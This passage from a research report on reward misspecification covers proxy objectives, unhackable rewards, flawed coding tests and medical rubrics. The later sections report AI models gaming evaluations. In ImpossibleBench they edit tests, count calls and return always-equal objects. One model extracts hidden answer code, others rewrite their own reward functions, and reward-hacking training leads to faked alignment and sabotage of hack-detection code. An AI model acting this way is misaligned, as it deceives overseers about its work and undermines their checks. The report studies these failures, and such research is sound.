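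That comes to about 0.3 megabytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a coding agent because they treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe. Describing one safe record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In practice, a single rule such as "nobody gets injured" excludes countless outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the multiplier would stay large because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But the extension still assumes that the groups are independent of one another, so it covers only part of what a general rule can do.

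An agent can also take account of everything people care about and still weigh it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, includes a model of such an agent, whose training guarantees that its values respond to every attribute that matters to people.

### When violating the criterion pays

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when an incomplete objective must eventually lead to a bad result. In their model, the state of the world consists of several numerical attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and a person's utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C represents the limit on resources. It also rises with every attribute and may not exceed zero, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot receives a proxy that rises with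 some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has reached its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could lower one further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. This is a precise version of Russell's remark that optimisers push omitted variables to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state need not be bad.

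Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad without limit:

- For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Here that means a bounded one: a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough, where "low enough" depends on u.

When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. This happens whichever attributes the proxy leaves out and whatever search method the robot uses. If the set isn't compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

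A world with two attributes, s₁ and s₂, illustrates the conditions. Neither attribute can fall below zero, their sum can be at most 10, and the proxy counts only s₁. Both start at 5, and the robot transfers resources from s₂ to s₁.

| s₁ | s₂ | Utility if U = ln s₁ + ln s₂ | Utility if U = √s₁ + √s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
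| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 | 3.17 |
| approaches 10 | approaches 0 | falls without limit | approaches 3.16 |

The robot does the same thing in both cases, and the proxy doubles from 5 to 10. The harm depends on how much the person needs s₂. A logarithm suits something like drinking water, where running out is a disaster, while a square root suits something a person would miss but could live without.

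Both utilities satisfy the compactness condition. The square root fails the other one, because s₂ can't go below zero and utility is still 3.16 there. With the logarithm, s₂ only has to be able to fall below about 0.10 for utility to drop under zero, and lower utility levels need lower values of s₂. (Strictly, the theorem requires a utility defined for negative numbers too, but the two conditions work in the same way here.)

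If utility were s₁ + s₂ and the attributes had no lowest value, compactness would fail. The robot could raise s₁ and lower s₂ forever while the total stayed at 10, and the person would lose nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the difference by sensitivity, their term for the change in utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute. At the start, sensitivity is the same for s₁ and s₂. Once s₂ has fallen to 0.1, sensitivity is 99 times as high for s₂ as for s₁ under the logarithm, but only about 10 times as high under the square root.

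The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimising it first raises utility and then lowers it below its starting level. The loss is limited under these formulas, however. A proxy that adds the two counted attributes ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20. The example is therefore more like the square root than the logarithm.

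The theorem depends on attributes competing for resources, which not all omitted attributes do. Some even improve along with the proxy.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where optimisation ends up, while Skalse and colleagues looked for a guarantee that covers every step on the way. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Any policy change that raises the expected proxy return therefore cannot lower the expected true return. The definition allows ties, so two policies may have equal proxy returns even when one is better under the true reward.

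In the house-cleaning robot example, rewarding the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was unhackable when each room was worth 1. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses a ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), while the proxy ranks the two rooms higher (2 against 1).

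These proxies are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose again that every room is worth 1 and the proxy omits the kitchen. One policy always cleans only the attic, so its proxy and true returns are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten, so its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, although the rewards haven't changed.

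The general proof also uses mixtures. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. A robot can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected return passes through every value between the worst and the best, so under each reward, any other policy has the same expected return as some mixture. If a policy matches the λ = 0.6 mixture under one reward and the λ = 0.4 mixture under the other, its return is higher than that of the λ = 0.5 mixture under the first reward and lower under the second, which makes the pair hackable. Since the pair is unhackable, the two values of λ must be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

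This short version covers robots that pick a policy at random and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise at each step. Their abstract gives the result as "one of them is constant", but the theorem also allows the two rewards to give the same ranking. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible, or only those that choose almost without randomness.

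For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, some useful unhackable proxy always exists as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. A designer can find one by starting with the true reward and altering it gradually until two policies are tied, just before their order would reverse. At that point, no pair has been reversed. But a designer who just drops a term won't necessarily arrive at such a proxy.

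Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even when the only reversals involve behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

Marklund and colleagues, in their paper defining catastrophic performance, object that knowing a reward is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. For example, a cleaning robot that chooses the attic over the kitchen and bedroom forgoes 0.9 of a clean room, but still leaves the house cleaner than it would be with no robot. Laidlaw and colleagues propose an alternative definition, under which a policy is reward hacking only if it does worse than a chosen reference policy. Marklund and colleagues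 reply that a single reference isn't enough to distinguish slightly worse from far worse.

### Whether the search gets there

A loophole in a reward specification does harm only if the search finds it. Suppose finding it requires five particular actions in a row, with four actions to choose from at each step. An agent acting at random takes the right five about once in 1,024 attempts, so it would find the loophole nearly 100 times in 100,000 attempts. If the loophole requires ten actions, the odds fall to about one in a million, and 100,000 attempts have only a 9 percent chance of finding it even once. Partial rewards along the way and a better search method both improve those odds.

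Better search can therefore reveal previously unseen behaviour in a familiar environment. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated running robot. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that it could move by cartwheeling, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Pan and colleagues systematically tested the effect of capability in 2022, using nine proxies. Some were misweighted, one had the wrong scope, and others were of a kind they called ontological. An ontological proxy replaces a quantity with a different one meant to express the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.

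| Simulated task | Faulty proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic with some self-driving cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Social distancing in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also ran some checks with longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. There too, the true reward tended to fall as capability rose, though it fell only slightly with better observations.

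The sudden drops happened when larger networks switched to different behaviour. In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are ten cars, including the self-driving one, and all travel at 20 metres per second when it merges. If it stops instead and the other nine speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the self-driving car never arrives. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this switch.

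A correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have revealed the problem either. In most of the tasks, runs that scored well on the proxy also tended to score well on the true reward, even when training on the proxy had lowered a policy's true reward. The correlation was weaker after training than before, but still high.

In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks did better on both one proxy and the true reward, which was the game score. The proxy omitted the score and rewarded the player's plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

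These experiments predate today's language-model agents. Each network learned only one task, and a larger network isn't always more capable. The experiments showed that greater capability can turn a harmless omission into a harmful one, but they can't show how often this happens because the researchers chose the nine proxies themselves.

### Do stronger models exploit more?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites Pan and colleagues' results in predicting that rewards will become harder to specify as systems improve. More capable systems produce more complex work, which is harder to judge. Its example is a system rewarded for making money on the stock market, which earns the most by manipulating prices illegally. Recent tests on language models have had more mixed results.

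*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for each separate feature, while hidden tests checked that the features worked together, as the written specification also required. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. All the models came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but those with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had a lower pass rate on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

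This measure includes honest mistakes. A model that tries to build a working database but fails to make the parts fit together has the same kind of gap as one that memorises the test answers. The trend shows that good visible scores are less trustworthy when the model is weaker, but it doesn't establish that weaker models look for loopholes more often, because they also make more honest mistakes.

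The opposite trends may also reflect a difference between the tasks. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, stopping the car scored higher than merging, so better optimisation favoured stopping. In SpecBench, a genuine solution passes every visible test, so no shortcut can score higher. A strong model can get full marks by solving the task, while a weaker one may get them only by taking a shortcut. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, capability should increase exploitation when the loophole scores higher than the intended behaviour, and may reduce it when both score the same.

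Harder tasks would then produce more shortcuts at any level of capability, and Zhao and colleagues did find larger gaps on larger programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points when the reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points when it had over 25,000. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap grew.

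*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured shortcuts more directly by giving models multi-step jobs with tools and logging their actions. The logs can show, for example, a model copying answers from a file meant only for the grader. Thirteen models from four companies had exploit rates between 0 and 13.9 percent. The clearest comparison was between two models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited the tasks 0.6 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so 13.9 percent of the time. The models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, because the two went through different training pipelines.

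Other results don't settle the question of size either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents in small grid puzzles kept exploiting their proxy as the models grew to 14 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking in a coding environment appeared only in models that also showed a measurable ability to reason about the evaluator, such as predicting what it would accept. This supports the idea that a model needs a minimum of skill to use a loophole, but it doesn't show what happens well above that minimum.

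*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of language-model evaluations, declines to infer any general effect of scale from exploit rates across models. That caution seems right, because models of different sizes usually also differ in training and prompts, and studies differ in their tasks and in what they count as an exploit.

### What can hold a system back

A system might not exploit a reachable loophole if its training stops soon enough. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, if the world instead starts with s₁ at 1 and s₂ at 9, utility begins at 2.20. As the robot moves resources to s₁, utility rises to 3.22 at the midpoint, returns to 2.20 when s₁ reaches 9, and then falls without limit. A robot that stops while s₁ is between 1 and 9 leaves the person better off, even though its proxy ignores s₂.

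Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some region around the starting point, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. The result assumes that the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the start, that it weighs them as the person does, and that the robot wastes no resources. The proof doesn't give the size of the region.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for policies and call it Goldilocks' Law. They start with a set of equally likely policies, P₀, and let the agent choose new probabilities, P, that maximise

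λ × (expected proxy return) − D(P‖P₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as P moves away from P₀, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(λ × its proxy return), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a million policies start out equally likely. Of these, 900,000 do nothing and earn a proxy return and a true return of 0. Another 99,999 do the task and earn 1 on both measures. The last one exploits a gap in the specification, earning a proxy return of 2 and a true return of −100.

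| λ | Probability of doing the task | Probability of exploiting the gap | Average proxy return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.014% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 97% | 0.39% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 1.18 | −17.2 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 2.00 | −99.98 |

With moderate pressure, the agent learns the task because policies that do it are common from the start. The exploit has the highest proxy return but starts out so rare that it takes much more pressure to make it likely. The average proxy return rises with each row of the table, so a designer who watched only that number would see steady improvement. When the exploit is more severe, the average true return starts to fall at lower pressure. At λ = 6 the agent is better at the task than at λ = 3 and exploits the gap in only about 1 run in 250, but the average true return has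 already fallen.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy and some λ will do better than the starting value, however little information the designer supplies about the true reward, provided that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. They don't show how to find the right λ, or that a given designer's proxy will work.

Language models also have tendencies before reward training begins. Ngo and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, and then undergoes reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version, much as D does in the formula. If the earlier version rarely cheats, this penalty helps keep cheating rare.

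Pretraining can also make loopholes easier to find. An agent that starts from random actions has to discover an exploit by chance, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about how software tests and graders work. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a model that knows enough about its own situation could behave well most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalising the exploits that supervisors catch could then train the model to use ones they miss.

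Habits from later training seem to limit exploits up to a point. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks, but models with near-zero rates exploited more on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that this training suppresses exploits only while an honest solution remains manageable. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* likewise reports that safety behaviour can partly suppress hacking in models that can reason about the evaluator.

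*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in less than 1 percent of trials in new environments, but neither retraining the models not to exploit the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review calls the series of tasks artificial and leaves open whether models would develop the same behaviour under natural conditions.

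## Tests and rubrics as rewards for language models

Developers often use tests to train language models to write code. The model gets a task description, such as a bug report, and writes a program or changes an existing one. The training software then runs the tests on the code and, in the simplest version, gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the test results, so any requirement that no test checks is a missing criterion, even if the description states it.

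One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose each attempt earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and a model makes eight attempts. Two solve the task, one passes by exploiting a loophole, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. All three passing attempts score 0.625 above the average, so training reinforces the loophole as strongly as the real solutions. On a harder task where only the loophole attempt passes, it scores 0.875 above the average and is the only one that training reinforces.

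### Three tests for leap years

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. The designer writes three tests: 1996 and 2000 should give yes, and 2023 should give no. Each program below passes all three.

| Program | Correct answers for the 400 years from 1801 to 2200 |
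|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 400 |
| Answers yes if the year is divisible by 4 | 397 |
| Stores the test answers: yes for 1996 and 2000, otherwise no | 305 |
| Answers yes if the year is even | 297 |

A program that answers yes or no for each of 400 years can give 2⁴⁰⁰ different sets of answers. Three tests fix three of the answers, so 2³⁹⁷ sets would pass, and only one of them is entirely correct. Testing another year halves that number, but a hundred tests would still leave 2³⁰⁰. Tests alone can exclude every wrong program only if they cover every input, and most programs accept far too many inputs for that.

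These counts exaggerate the practical difficulty, because nobody would write most of the wrong programs. The tests mainly need to catch the mistakes and shortcuts a model is likely to produce. Ten extra tests on randomly chosen years would expose the stored answers about 94 percent of the time, but would expose the divisible-by-4 program only about 7 percent of the time, because that program is wrong for just three years (1900, 2100 and 2200). To catch it reliably, the designer has to know about century years and test one. Random tests are likely to miss any rare error, including one that does severe harm.

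### Patches that passed and were wrong

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of coding ability, takes its tasks from problems people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch, which is a change to the project's code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix and doesn't break anything the older tests check. SWE-bench evaluates models rather than training them, but its tests have the same form as a training reward and can have the same gaps.

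In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. They ran the new tests on the human fix and on coding agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across two subsets of the benchmark.

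| Subset | Tasks with inadequate tests | Passing patches on those tasks | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 23 of 300 | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26 of 500 | 584 | 92 (16%) |

The percentages of wrong patches apply only to the affected tasks, so the 28 percent for Lite is not a share of all its passing patches. But the new tests can't have caught every error. The paper's figure of 345 wrongly accepted patches is higher than the total in the table because it also includes patches accepted because of errors in the software that reads the test results.

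In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data, but the original test only covered a case where both x and y had gaps. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a gap. It could also pair the wrong values when the lists had equal lengths. If x is 1, 2, gap, 4 and y is 5, gap, 7, 8, removing the gaps separately pairs 2 with 7.

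This looks like an honest but incomplete fix. SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the model, so an agent can't easily exploit gaps in them deliberately. But if a developer used the same tests as a reward, training would reinforce the incomplete fix whether or not the model had meant to cheat.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests can also make a specification too narrow. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults, and had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks before keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the retained tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138.

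In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. The remaining 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

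OpenAI called tests that demand particular details "narrow" and tests that check extra features "wide". In this report's terms, both make the specification too narrow. The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those its model often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones.

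A test that rejects correct work can reward a model for remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. If developers trained on such tasks, a model that solved the stated problem without knowing about the parameter would get no reward.

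OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The main faults included over-strict tests and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers identified inadequate coverage as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for a review that relied mainly on AI agents. OpenAI says the over-strict tests arose because the tests were originally written to check one particular change to the code. Writing more tests based on that change may close loopholes but also reject more correct alternatives. Yu and colleagues' method carries the same risk because it compares patches with the human fix, so their manual checks are important.

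### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers often use a rubric to reward answers that no test suite can check, such as medical advice or an explanation of a research field. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual method, in which somebody writes a list of criteria for each question, a language model grades the answer on each one, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the answer meets.

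HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics written by physicians to 5,000 medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a value between −10 and +10 points. Positive values reward correct or helpful content, and negative ones penalise misinformation or harmful suggestions. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the total positive points available.

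Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending the user to an emergency department, 7 for listing warning signs, 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and 3 for giving advice about fluids. It deducts 10 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. The positive points total 25.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends the user to an emergency department | 10 | 0.40 |
| Covers everything except the emergency department | 15 | 0.60 |
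| Covers everything but recommends the dangerous dose | 25 − 10 = 15 | 0.60 |
| Gives advice about fluids and recommends the dangerous dose | 3 − 10 = −7 | −0.28 |
| Contains nothing relevant | 0 | 0 |

The short answer might save the user's life, but it scores below an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. The rubric contains a criterion for severe failure, but its penalty is too small. Because each criterion can subtract at most 10 points, enough good advice can outweigh one dangerous recommendation, just as enough deliveries can outweigh a finite collision penalty.

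Training rewards can also discard negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single HealthBench conversation can score below zero, and that the benchmark raises only a negative average to zero. A common training reward instead raises each answer's negative score to zero. Advice about fluids that includes a dangerous dose then earns the same reward as an irrelevant answer, and making the advice more dangerous doesn't lower its reward.

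### Rubrics that leave out what to avoid

A rubric can fail because the grading model misapplies it or because it omits something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then compared its grades with those from a panel of three leading models.

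With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores soon levelled off. The researchers examined each criterion that the grader newly credited the trained model with meeting, and checked whether all three panel members disagreed. In medicine, the weighted share of new credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. In 36 percent of all incorrect credits, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted an answer that supplied only some of them.

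Even with a strong grader, training on the rubrics made medical answers worse in some ways. A panel of three models compared answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the later answers on 85.8 percent of questions, but without them it preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 percent. On a scale of 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

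Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6 percent. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. HealthBench gives a smaller share of its weight, 76.1 percent, to the presence of content.

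The researchers suggest that desirable content is easier to list than the many ways an answer could mislead or digress, just as it is hard to list every object a robot must not break. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is only correlational, because they did not retrain a model on rebalanced rubrics. AI models also served as the judges in both comparisons, so the result shows that two ways of using the same judges disagree, but it does not measure harm to patients.

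### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. A correct decision about emergency treatment may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, although the decision takes much more skill. A model that misses the decision can then make up the points with easy advice.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with medical rubrics as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training reward, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, used to judge whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When a prompt said only that a baby had a fever, the model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case,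 one of which required that the advice to seek care not get lost in the text.

Before training, the researchers made small edits to the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. A harmless paraphrase moved it by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. The grouped reward in the table below gives credit for a set of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. The failure clauses name errors, such as delaying urgent care, that void the credit for a whole group.

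| Edit to the answer | Simple sum | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk medical test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The needless test had almost no effect under the simple sum because there was no failure criterion for it. The key advice had a criterion, but too little of the reward depended on it.

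Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the separate physician criteria. The full method, with failure clauses, reached 36.8, and its HealthBench score rose to 35.0. The way points were added up therefore contributed to the loss, but the rubrics themselves may have contributed too, since most of the loss remained after grouping. The untrained model's score of 54.1 also overstates its quality, because it gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed requirements.

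The damage varied by domain. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and two judges disagreed completely about science. Medicine may be unusually vulnerable because one wrong decision can make the rest of an answer worthless.

Other researchers have focused on the rubric's wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that meet a rubric's literal wording but violate its meaning. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This may weaken some shortcuts, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric never had.

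### Tasks that only cheating can pass

A model that writes an overlong answer may be following the incentives of its training. Coding tests can provide clearer evidence that a model has departed from its instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, so that no program could both follow the description and pass the tests. It told models to follow the description and counted every pass as cheating.

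The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9 percent.

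The conflicting version provides stronger evidence than the one-off version. A model might pass a one-off task because it believes the test is right and the description is mistaken. It would then be failing to follow instructions, but its judgement could be sincere. In the conflicting version, no ordinary function can pass, because it would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Some models passed by editing the tests despite instructions not to. Others counted how many times the tests had called the function and changed the answer accordingly, or returned an object that compared as equal to whatever the tests checked it against.

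Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a looser prompt, but 1 percent under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the stricter prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when it was given the option to stop and flag the problem for a person. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

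Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, though models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Some models may still have tried to cheat and failed, since cheating is unlikely to work without knowing the tests.

The tasks leave no honest way to pass, and in most of the experiments the model could read the tests and try several times, so these percentages don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work. They do show that a model given the right description can still satisfy the tests instead of following it. Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of large general-purpose models can make old failures of this kind worse.

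### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that o3 and other leading models were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to cheat. Zhong and colleagues mention a case in which a model replaced the function that returns the time in order to trick the scoring software.

METR (2026) found a more serious version of the problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted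 hidden code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, but changing the definition of success raises the estimate more than twentyfold. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the tests by any means. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several long and informative tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

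METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of existing systems. OpenAI had a right to review the report under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

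A model that learns to exploit coding tests may also learn something more general, as Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack coding rewards and trained it in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned the hacks, as expected.

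The model also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. In separate tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools.

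When the training prompt included permission to hack in this setting, the model still learned to hack, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want only if its hacking goes against its instructions. The reward was equally broad in both cases, so breadth alone can't explain the wider misconduct.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and picked vulnerable environments, so the experiment shows that such a spread can happen but not how often it does. It also suggests that the severity of a missing coding criterion is hard to judge from its direct results. Even if the worst of these is a useless program, the habits that the omission encourages could do more damage elsewhere.

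### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible. Did the specification fail to limit how the agents could pursue their goal?

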